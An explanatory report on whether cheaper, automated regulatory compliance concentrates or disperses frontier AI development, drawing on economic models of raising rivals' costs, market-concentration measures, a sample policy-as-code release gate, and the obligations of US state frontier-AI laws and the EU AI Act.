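# Does automating regulatory compliance concentrate or disperse frontier AI development?

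## What compliance automation is and how concentration is measured

Compliance automation is the use of software for compliance work that people used to do, such as reading the rules, testing a product against them, keeping records, and writing reports for regulators or auditors. The software now includes AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks largely on their own. Companies that develop AI fall under a growing number of laws and also build the tools that could make those laws cheap to obey. Scholars disagree about how the tools will affect competition with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available.

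The argument that automation disperses AI development starts from fixed costs, which do not grow with a firm's size or output. If a law requires a report that costs every firm the same, a small firm spends a larger share of its revenue on it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, said on a Lawfare podcast that Meta, Google and OpenAI have whole teams of lawyers following the latest regulation, and that those teams cost very little relative to revenue. If automation makes the report nearly free, the small firm should gain most. The law professor Paul Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects low-cost consultancies to do the work with AI, giving start-ups the same near-zero compliance cost as the largest firms.

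The opposing view is that automation still favours large developers. A large developer can build compliance software into its own systems and spread the expense over billions in sales, while a small one buys whatever a vendor offers. Ohm writes optimistically that the companies under AI rules will be "best positioned to harness the power of AI" to cut their burden, but the largest of those companies have the strongest models and the most engineers to apply them. The rules themselves can also favour large companies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that some people prefer light regulation because they fear that early rules will entrench existing companies. Ohm also warns that if compliance is cheap, lawmakers may be tempted to write rules too complex for any human to follow.

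### What a firm pays to comply

Officials who estimate the cost of new regulation often use the OECD's (2014) definitions. Its guidance defines compliance costs as what businesses and others subject to a rule spend to comply with it, plus what the government spends to administer and enforce it. For competition between firms, the government's spending matters little compared with a firm's own compliance cost, which is what the firm spends to meet a legal requirement and to show that it has met it.

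Part of that is administrative cost, the money that goes on paperwork such as documenting, reporting and filing. The OECD ties it to "information obligations", and these include a duty merely to keep records ready in case an inspector wants them. The rest is substantive cost, which goes on changing the product or the organisation: new equipment, stronger security, a release that slips by a quarter. (Economists would book the sales lost to a late release as an opportunity cost, the return that the firm would have earned otherwise. For a developer in a race it may be the largest item of all.)

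In practice, it can be hard to separate compliance paperwork from the product it covers. The certificate for a steel beam, for example, could count as paperwork or as part of the beam. Builders of nuclear plants pay extra for ordinary materials because of quality-control and quality-assurance requirements, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that this premium makes up 23 per cent of the cost of the concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of the steel.

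The administrative part of compliance is the easiest to automate. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks that an agent working at a computer could do, including following changes in the law, turning requirements into internal procedures, filing transparency reports, preparing staff training and writing to the regulator. The list also covers some substantive costs. AI models can attack other models to find their flaws, run safety tests, and do much of the work of protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period. If a law forbids a developer to distribute a model's weights for six months, better software does not reduce the delay. Ohm adds to these limits rules that require people to deal with one another, such as board review or public consultation.

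Ohm's forecast of near-zero cost covers paperwork, office work and due diligence, including work that takes judgement. It leaves out the cost of changing behaviour and design to meet a law's requirements. The costs he counts could therefore fall to zero while a firm still bore most of what the law costs it. The OECD estimates that substantive costs, such as those of changing behaviour and design, and the government's own costs together make up the majority of regulatory costs in most circumstances.

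### A rule written as a program

Policy-as-code is the most literal form of compliance automation. Engineers write a rule as a program that automatically checks a system and records the result. They can then track versions of the rule and test it like other software, as *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) points out.

Open Policy Agent, a free program of this kind, comes with a worked example from network security. In words, the rule is that no server reachable from the internet may use the insecure "http" protocol, and no server at all may use "telnet". The program takes a list of servers, ports and networks, works out which servers are reachable from the internet, and returns those that break the rule. It returns two of the five sample servers, one for breaking each part of the rule.

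Now take a rule that an AI developer might face: no model is released without a signed evaluation report. In simplified code the check could look like this:

```
RULE release_gate, version 3
INPUT model, report, approved_signers

violations = []
if report is missing:
    add "no evaluation report" to violations
else:
    if report.model_fingerprint != fingerprint(model):
        add "report is about a different model" to violations
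    if report.signature is not valid
       or report.signer is not in approved_signers:
        add "no valid signature" to violations

decision = "allow" if violations is empty, else "block"
save time, rule version, fingerprint(model),
     report, violations, decision
```

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. It stops a team from getting one model evaluated and releasing another. When somebody presses the button to publish, the release system runs the check and goes ahead only if the answer is "allow". Suppose an engineer tries with an unsigned report. The record might read:

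```
time:        2026-12-01 14:02
rule:        release_gate, version 3
model:       9f3c71
report:      eval-0412
violations:  no valid signature
decision:    block
```

A year later, an auditor can pick any released model, find its log entry, and recompute the fingerprint. If nobody could have edited the log, this check takes minutes, whereas a manual audit would mean asking people to find old e-mails.

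The check costs almost nothing to run, but it proves little. A one-page report containing only the words "looks fine" passes if the right person signed it. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes this limit in general terms: policy engines work on the formal state of a system, and the data they handle does not include claims about where an AI decision came from. Somebody still has to do the evaluation, which is the expensive part.

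Researchers are extending such gates to the whole model development process. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes one design with checks at the data, model, explanation and audit stages, each producing a record linked to a legal requirement. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) use a file format from US federal cybersecurity for compliance evidence, which they generate as a by-product of training. They tested this on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging model. Both are high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, but neither is a general-purpose model of the kind frontier developers train.

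Two other kinds of tool often go by the same name. Evidence-collection software gathers access lists, settings and logs from a company's systems and sorts them under the headings of a standard, ready for an outside auditor. It saves clerical hours but blocks nothing. AI agents start further back, from the text of the law: they read it, work out what it requires of this company, and draft the documents. Their output can vary from run to run and can be wrong, whereas a coded rule gives the same answer to the same input every time. (In finance, all of this goes under the label RegTech, technology that firms buy to meet regulation.)

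Agents and coded rules can also work together. The system in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses language models to turn policy documents into executable rules, with automatic checks during the conversion, and the study compares the results with rules that humans extracted from the same documents. That comparison matters because a mistake in interpreting the law carries into every later compliance check. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) promises better compliance through algorithms that remove "the potential for human error", but a person or a model must first decide what the law means.

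### Three kinds of small developer

"Small developer" can mean three quite different companies.

A challenger is a smaller or newer company that trains its own general-purpose models and could reach the frontier. France's Mistral and China's Moonshot and Z.ai are plausible examples. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists three notable 2025 models each from Moonshot and Z.ai, compared with 19 from OpenAI.

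A smaller frontier developer already works at the frontier but has fewer resources than the leaders. xAI was one at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that xAI then had computing power equal to 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against about 1.7 million for OpenAI. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so a smaller developer is not necessarily short of money.

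A downstream developer builds products on models that other companies trained. For example, a start-up might sell a contract-review tool that sends every contract to a rented model. Such a developer may never be subject to the duties that lawmakers reserve for frontier developers, usually by setting a threshold of computing power, but it can fall under rules about particular uses such as credit or medicine.

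If cheaper compliance lets a thousand more contract-review start-ups survive, the market for AI products becomes more dispersed. But those start-ups all rent their models, and if they rent from the two or three leading suppliers, compliance automation also concentrates frontier AI development.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of a capability. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI: take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent,

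40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points counts as a significant increase. If the smallest firm in the example closed and its customers went to the other three in proportion to their size, the index would rise to about 3,580.

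Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight, which is a problem when the concern is about challengers. If a company with 0.5% of that market closed, the index would rise by only about 30 points, even if it was the only company about to reach the frontier. The U.S. Department of Justice also allows counting the significant competitors instead, which it finds most useful when a wide gap separates them from smaller rivals.

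Measured concentration in AI also depends on what the shares are shares of, and revenue shows the most concentration. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August 2026, while every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Even so, the HHI varies widely with how the market is defined. The two companies contribute roughly 1,450 points if the market is all generative AI, which one estimate puts at almost $200 billion a year, but a market of just those two would score about 5,300. Their revenues are also not quite comparable, because on sales through cloud platforms Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI only its cut, which makes Anthropic look larger.

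Computing power appears more concentrated when measured by ownership than by use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers probably used less than half. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips. Five large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

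Concentration can also be measured by counting the firms at the frontier. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports ratings from a public site where people compare models' answers and vote. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. On the usual formula for such ratings, the gap between first and fourth means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53 times in 100. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind. By this measure the frontier was fairly crowded, though the report cautions that companies may partly tune their models to the site.

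These measures can diverge because they depend on different things. Revenue depends on products and customers' habits, computing power depends on capital and long contracts, and capability depends on how fast methods spread. xAI was second in that ranking, though its revenue was under $1 billion a year in the latest figures from before SpaceX bought it. A compliance tool that kept one more company at the frontier could leave revenue shares almost unchanged.

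### The effect of the rule and the effect of the tool

A hypothetical new law costs every developer $2 million a year, with $1.5 million going to paperwork and $0.5 million to product changes. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million, but 0.2 per cent for one that brings in $1 billion. Some small companies close. A researcher who compares the market before and after the law measures the effect of the rule, which is the change that a new legal requirement causes.

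A few years later, software cuts the paperwork by 80 per cent while the law stays the same. The cost of compliance falls to $0.8 million, which is 8 per cent of the small company's revenue and 0.08 per cent of the large one's. The effect of the tool is the change in the market that cheaper compliance causes under the same requirement.

Automating compliance may not reverse a rule's effect on concentration. Small firms driven out by the compliance burden might return once software removes most of it, but they may have left because of the $0.5 million in costs that the software did not reduce, because they feared a fine, or because the law banned what they were selling. Closed firms seldom reopen when compliance gets cheaper, since their staff and customers have gone elsewhere. Lawmakers may also change the requirement, whereas *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts falling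 costs "holding regulation levels constant".

Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* proposes an automatability trigger, a clause under which a rule takes effect only once software can do the compliance work below a set price. Its sample clause caps that price at $10,000 per model evaluation and requires that every firm under the law be able to buy the software on fair terms, so that the rule does not shield larger firms from competition. Under such a law, the compliance burden and the software that eases it would arrive at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects.

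To isolate the effect of compliance software, a researcher needs to compare firms with and without it under the same unchanged law, where the difference isn't just that richer firms bought it. Such cases are hard to find. It is much easier to study what happens when a law takes effect, so most of the evidence comes from the introduction of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened financial controls at US public companies, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. These studies can show how heavily the burden fell on small firms, and so how much burden there was for cheaper compliance to reduce. Whether reducing it would have changed which firms stayed in the market has to be measured separately.

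## Economic models of who gains when compliance gets cheaper

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in paperwork. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion a year and 20 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. In *RegTech*, a set of slides on US broker-dealers, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues point out that the large firm is happy with such a cost, although it would never have spent the money voluntarily.

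Shares of revenue show how heavy a cost is, but they don't settle whether a firm enters the market. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, assume that a firm produces only if its gross profit exceeds its fixed costs. With compliance split into its parts, the condition for entry becomes:

```
π(n) − r × c  >  K + A + S
```

Here π(n) is the gross profit the firm expects when n firms compete, before the other costs in the condition, and it falls as n rises. The firm makes r model releases, each costing c in compliance work. On the right, A is the fixed administrative cost, S is the fixed substantive cost, and K is all other fixed costs, such as training runs and staff.

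The following four cases use invented round numbers to illustrate how the effects of the same technical advance can depend on who owns the tool and how lawmakers react.

### A tool that everyone can buy

A vendor offers software that does the $10 million of paperwork for $1 million. The large developer's burden drops to 0.02 per cent of revenue and the small one's to 2 per cent. The small developer's burden is still a hundred times heavier as a share of revenue, so the ratio alone doesn't show that both burdens have fallen.

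But whether a company enters depends on the dollar amount of A. A company that expects to have $6 million left after every cost except A stays out when A is $10 million and enters when A is $1 million.

The large developer also saves $9 million, but it may still end up worse off if the software lets a newcomer enter the market. If the newcomer takes all of its $50 million in sales from the large developer, which earns a 30% gross margin, the large developer loses $15 million in gross profit and is $6 million worse off overall.

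How much easier entry becomes depends on K. For a challenger that needs $500 million for computing power and staff, fixed costs fall from $510 million to $501 million, a drop of less than 2 per cent. For a downstream developer that needs only $2 million, they fall from $12 million to $3 million. The same software could therefore bring many new companies into the market for AI products while leaving the frontier almost unchanged.

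### A tool built in-house

Now suppose the law requires compliance work that costs $2 million for each model release. A developer can build a tool for $8 million that cuts that cost to $0.2 million. The tool saves $1.8 million per release, so it pays for itself only with the fifth release.

| Releases | Total cost by hand | Total cost with the tool | Cheaper option, per release |
|---|---|---|---|
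| 1 | $2m | $8.2m | $2m |
| 3 | $6m | $8.6m | $2m |
| 5 | $10m | $9m | $1.8m |
| 19 | $38m | $11.8m | $0.62m |
| 40 | $80m | $16m | $0.4m |

Before the tool existed, every developer paid $2 million per release. A developer that builds the tool and uses it for 40 releases pays an average of $0.4 million each, while a developer with a single release still pays $2 million. In the entry condition, building the tool adds $8 million to the fixed cost A and cuts the per-release cost c by nine-tenths, to $0.2 million.

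The small firm's own costs haven't changed, but its expected profit may have fallen. Once a further release costs the large developer only $0.2 million in compliance, it has reason to ship the minor versions and specialised models that it used to skip. Some of those will compete in the niches where a small firm hoped to start, which lowers π(n).

Real release counts suggest that this handicap would be serious for some challengers and temporary for others. At 19 releases a year, OpenAI's pace in Stanford HAI's count, the tool pays for itself within months. At three a year, the pace of Moonshot and Z.ai, it does not pay for itself in the first year, but by the end of the second it has cost $9.2 million, compared with $12 million for compliance by hand. A challenger that can raise $8 million and expects to survive two years would therefore build it too.

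The large developer could lose the advantage of building its compliance tool in-house if a vendor sold one. A vendor with fifty customers, each making one release, could cover its costs by charging each customer $0.36 million, which is less than the large developer pays. The in-house advantage lasts only if the tool works solely with its builder's systems, or if the seller charges far more than its costs.

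### A tool with one powerful seller

If a single company sells the software that automates the $10 million of annual paperwork in the earlier example, it can charge $9.9 million because it has no competitor. Customers buy because that is still less than $10 million, but A falls by only 1 per cent and the seller keeps nearly all of the saving. The company that could afford $6 million still stays out, even though the work itself now costs almost nothing to do.

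An independent seller that can tell its customers apart and charge them different prices will offer the newcomer the software for $5.9 million, since that is better than no sale. A seller that also develops models has a reason to refuse the sale, because the newcomer would compete for the customers who buy its models.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, call a similar manoeuvre a vertical price squeeze. A dominant firm takes over the supply of an input its competitors need and charges them more for it. The firm gives up some profit on the input but earns more on the final product because its competitors' costs have risen.

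The cost of manual work limits how much a seller can charge for compliance software. No developer will pay $12 million for software that replaces $10 million of work. The limit is lower for large customers, because they can also build their own. With the figures for releases, a developer making 40 of them will pay at most $0.4 million each, while a developer making one will pay up to $2 million. A seller that sets each price just under the customer's next-best option charges the small developer five times as much per release.

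A dominant supplier does not always squeeze the competitors it supplies, even when it has considered doing so. *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Scheffman and Higgins, describes a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether the major oil companies were squeezing independent petrol sellers. Scheffman, then a staff economist there, was assigned to find a theory to support the case. The companies' documents contained many worries about the independents and hints of plans to shut them out. Yet the independents were gaining market share, largely because the majors were selling them surplus output. A frontier developer with spare computing capacity might likewise prefer to sell it to a competitor rather than try to weaken that competitor.

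Competition between sellers would push the price down towards cost and restore the first case. A legal duty to sell on fair terms, like the one in Lawfare's sample clause, could have some of the same effect, though someone would have to decide what price is fair.

### Lawmakers ask for more

The discussion so far has assumed that the law stays the same. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that it won't. The title refers to William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. In Chang's account, the cost of compliance has limited regulation, since policymakers had to weigh their goals against the burden. If AI lowers that cost, new rules may multiply and recreate the work that AI took over.

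mkbaio, a blogger, welcomes much the same prospect. When AI can fill in a complicated tax form for a few cents, lawmakers can add a hundred special cases that make the tax better, and more regulation becomes worth having. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* likewise treats AI progress as a hedge against the cost of AI rules.

The effect on entry depends on what the new rules contain. Suppose one requirement costs $10 million in paperwork (A) and $2 million in changes to the product (S), for a total of $12 million. Software cuts the paperwork to $1 million, so the total falls to $3 million. Lawmakers notice how cheap compliance has become and impose four such requirements instead of one. The total returns to $12 million, but A is now $4 million and S, the substantive cost that software cannot reduce, is $8 million.

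A firm without the software now pays $48 million for compliance, four times what it paid before automation. The new rules also strengthen a monopoly seller, which can now charge almost $40 million for software that replaces $40 million of manual work. If lawmakers write rules on the assumption that every firm has the software, and one company sets its price, cheap compliance could concentrate a market even when the software is excellent.

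Chang's main historical parallel is air pollution. As control technology improved and costs fell, US regulators tightened standards and covered more pollutants. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 were far more complex than the 1970 statute. But pollution equipment is a substantive cost, not a paperwork cost, so the episode is weak evidence of how regulators would respond to cheaper paperwork. The 1990 amendments also added programmes on acid rain and the ozone layer, which lawmakers might have wanted regardless of compliance costs.

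The energy research that Chang cites suggests that the reversal would be partial. One review estimated the rebound, meaning the share of an efficiency gain cancelled by extra use, at 20 to 40 per cent, with another 20 to 30 per cent from price effects in oil markets. Nobody has measured the equivalent for regulation. If the rebound there were 40 per cent, $5.4 million of a $9 million saving would remain. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from the additional rules, so that A and S rise only for large developers.

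### Why a large firm may welcome a cost it also pays

In the first case, the large developer saved $9 million but could still end up worse off. Conversely, a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Salop and Scheffman set it out for a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The small firms sell until the price no longer covers the cost of one more unit, and the dominant firm serves the demand that they leave. When a rule makes each unit more expensive for the small firms, they sell less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more. It gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Their condition can be written like this:

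```
price rise  =  ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs))

the dominant firm gains if  price rise > ΔAC
```

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the small firms' elasticity of supply, εs, is the percentage by which their output grows for the same price rise.

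Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εs is 2. A rule adds $1 per unit to the small firms' costs and 20 cents to the dominant firm's. The price rises by about 62 cents, so the dominant firm gains 42 cents per unit. If customers are much more willing to leave, with ε at 8, the price rises by only 9 cents and the dominant firm loses 11 cents per unit. If demand is perfectly elastic, meaning that customers leave at the slightest increase, the price does not rise at all and the strategy fails. An AI developer would be in that position if its customers could easily switch to a model outside the law's reach.

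A fixed compliance cost, such as a yearly report, does not make it more expensive for an existing firm to serve one more customer. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) explains that such a cost can still keep a potential entrant's whole output off the market, because the entrant looks at its average cost when deciding whether to enter.

They also explain why burdening potential entrants is a "better buy" for a large firm than burdening existing competitors. Competitors that have already sunk money into the industry will spend heavily to defeat the rule, while potential entrants have less to lose and fight less. Yet the large firm gains just as much from keeping out a unit of new supply as from removing an existing one.

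Hviid and Olczak show that the strategy can work even when a rule raises every firm's fixed costs equally. In a standard model with identical firms and illustrative numbers, each firm earns a gross profit of $36 million if it is alone in the market, $16 million if there are two firms, $9 million if there are three, and $5.8 million if there are four. Each firm's fixed costs are $6 million, so the market has room for three firms, and each keeps $3 million.

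A new rule raises each firm's fixed costs from $6 million to $9 million. The third firm can no longer make a profit, so it leaves. The other two then make $7 million each, which is $4 million more than before, despite the higher fixed costs. If the rule had raised fixed costs only to $8.5 million, all three firms would have stayed and each would have made $2.5 million less. Once fixed costs pass $33 million, even a monopolist makes less than the $3 million it made before the rule.

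When a cost increase drives one of three identical firms out of the market, Hviid and Olczak assume that the firm behind the increase stays. They argue that its competitors will infer this, since no firm would pay to raise costs and then quit. They find that the strategy can be profitable in a wide range of models, even if the firm's own costs rise more than its competitors' do, and even if it isn't the most efficient firm.

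Compliance software reverses the rule's effect in this example. If it cuts fixed costs from $9 million to $6 million, a third firm can enter again, and the HHI falls from 5,000 to about 3,333. Each incumbent's profit drops from $7 million to $3 million, even though its own costs have fallen. The incumbents would therefore have good reason to keep such software for themselves, or to ask for stricter rules once everyone has it.

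Firms' lobbying fits the theory fairly well. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) model regulation that can raise both fixed costs and the cost of each unit. Large firms in the model favour stricter rules when the rules mostly raise fixed costs, but neither large nor small firms want rules that raise only the cost per unit. Their 2026 article on the research opens with a 2009 US law that imposed rules on testing, reporting and advertising on every cigarette maker. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while smaller companies fought it and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

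For that article, Macedoni and Weinberger analysed more than 20,000 US lobbying reports, using software trained on reports they had classified by hand. The software identified a firm's position correctly 86 to 87 per cent of the time. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th, and the link was stronger in concentrated industries. Among firms of the same size, those with heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation. Frontier developers are hard to classify this way because their most valuable assets are models and know-how, but some are also spending heavily on data centres.

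Compliance automation changes the split between fixed and per-unit costs, which this theory depends on. A developer that builds its own tool turns a per-release cost into a fixed cost, which large firms can bear and small ones can't. A vendor that charges per release turns a fixed cost into a per-release cost, so a small developer pays only for what it uses. Macedoni and Weinberger's reasoning implies that large developers would favor strict rules less as cheap pay-per-use software spreads.

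Large firms certainly have a motive to raise their competitors' costs, but there is less proof that doing so harms competition. Scheffman and Higgins stress that the strategy isn't necessarily anticompetitive, and that in theory prices could even fall. They reviewed two decades of research and litigation and found no convincing evidence that it had been a significant problem, except where firms used government to shut competitors out, which is the case that matters for compliance.

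### Lock-in and visible compliance

The entry condition treats compliance purely as a cost. It leaves out whether a firm that has paid the cost has made its product any safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model that question for a company that sells an AI system and a customer that builds the system into its work. The regulator appears only as a set of fixed rules and penalties. The moves come in this order:

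1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit, which covers things like documentation and access for evaluators. It also chooses how much to spend on mitigation, the work that actually makes harm less likely.
2. The customer sees both choices and decides whether to buy. It buys only if auditability reaches a minimum that the rules set. If it buys, it decides how closely to monitor the system, and from then on switching to another vendor is costly.
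3. Harm happens or it doesn't. The regulator can punish the vendor only if there is usable evidence, and evidence is more likely when the system is easy to audit and the customer is watching.

The vendor provides only the minimum auditability because that is enough to secure the sale. Providing more would cost money, win no more customers, and make evidence of harm more likely to reach the regulator.

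Mitigation follows a different calculation. The vendor keeps spending until a little more mitigation would cost as much as the penalties it avoids:

```
e* = (λF / ke) × (H + Δ)
```

In this formula, e* is the amount of mitigation, λF is the penalty and ke is the cost of mitigation. H measures the vendor's exposure through its own auditability and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. A customer that can't credibly leave has little use for evidence against its vendor, so it monitors less. This lowers H, and the vendor does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society.

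The paper works through three settings. The chance of harm without mitigation is 0.60, and the best amount of mitigation is also 0.60, which eliminates the harm.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

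The vendor is equally auditable in all three rows, so a regulator that checked only the paperwork would see no difference between them. Easier switching cuts the chance of harm by about 27 per cent. In the last row, the audit alone eliminates harm. With these numbers, any Δ above about 0.42 does so, however high the switching cost is. Monitoring drops to zero in that row because the customer has nothing left to look for.

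This model describes an AI vendor and its customers and does not cover entry into frontier development. The vendor has no competitors, the switching cost is fixed, and Burnat and Davidson chose the values for illustration without fitting them to data. The model therefore can't show whether automating compliance concentrates frontier AI development.

Some of the reasoning carries over. The formula for mitigation contains no term for the cost of documentation, so if software makes the documents cheaper and the minimum stays the same, the vendor produces the same documents, does the same amount of mitigation and keeps the savings.

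The model's closest thing to an entry condition is its participation condition, which requires the benefit of being adopted to exceed the sum of the auditability cost, the mitigation cost and the expected penalties. In the high lock-in setting, these are roughly 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08. Making paperwork free would remove the auditability cost and lower the threshold by about a sixth. A documentation tool would not reduce the mitigation cost or the expected penalties.

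Lawmakers who respond to cheaper paperwork by requiring more of it get better results here than in the fourth case. Suppose software cuts the cost of auditability by three-quarters and the regulator doubles the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4. The vendor spends the same on auditability as before, but it is now easier to catch, so it mitigates more. This lowers the chance of harm from 0.37 to about 0.25 in the high lock-in setting. A stricter requirement can therefore improve safety if it produces evidence that somebody can use against the vendor.

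Lock-in also affects entry, which the economic model leaves out. A challenger has to win customers who already use another company's AI model in their work. If that company also supplies their compliance software, their logs, test results and audit files may be in its format, so switching would require them to rebuild those records as well as replace the model. The compliance cost A may therefore have fallen to almost nothing while the challenger's profit π(n) has fallen further, because fewer customers are free to switch.

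## What compliance costs a frontier AI developer

Cheaper compliance can save a challenger at most what compliance already costs it. For a frontier developer in December 2026, that cost comes mainly from three US state laws and the EU's AI Act. No official body seems to have estimated the cost.

### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53 set the pattern for the American laws. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year.

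The same two thresholds appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. New York originally defined large developers by their computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the rewrite switched to revenue and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

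The laws apply to any developer, including a foreign one, whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads this as covering every major frontier developer in the world.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that the European Commission can also designate a model as having it.

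| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500m | $500m | $500m | none |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 | no |
| Maximum fine | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

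Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes one method based on hardware and another based on a model's parameters, or weights. A common version of the second multiplies the parameters active at each step by the amount of training text and then by six. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters for its 2025 model Kimi K2, and 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text:

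6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Moonshot's later models may have used far more. In 2025 *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier draft of the California law, listed only two developers known to have trained above 10²⁶, OpenAI and xAI. The list has surely grown since. Part of it will soon be public, because Illinois must publish the names of the large frontier developers that register there.

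The revenue threshold is the harder one for most challengers to meet. In You and Bye's figures, the dedicated AI developers with less revenue than Anthropic and OpenAI all made under $1 billion a year, so some of them probably fall below the $500 million threshold. xAI can no longer fall below it because SpaceX's revenue now counts too.

### What each developer has to do

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has little paperwork. For each new model, it must publish a short report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. One person could write this in a morning. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers.

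A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets risk thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its release reports and send the regulator a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months.

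AI agents could draft most of these documents. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make them easier for others to verify. All three states let developers put the information for a release report in a longer document, such as the system card they already publish with a model.

The substantive cost is harder to estimate, because a large developer must also follow its own framework, and it decides what to promise. The sponsors of SB 53, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If that is right, the law added little to the leading developers' costs. A company that had just passed $500 million in annual revenue might have to build its safety procedures from nothing, though it could start by copying from its competitors' frameworks, which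 are all online.

From January 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an outside firm every year to check whether they have met the law's safety and transparency requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the other two states. The lead auditor signs the report, which makes it an attestation (an outside auditor's signed statement about whether a firm's controls work as the firm says). Software can collect the evidence, but the auditor must be independent of the developer and have experience with people who understand frontier model safety.

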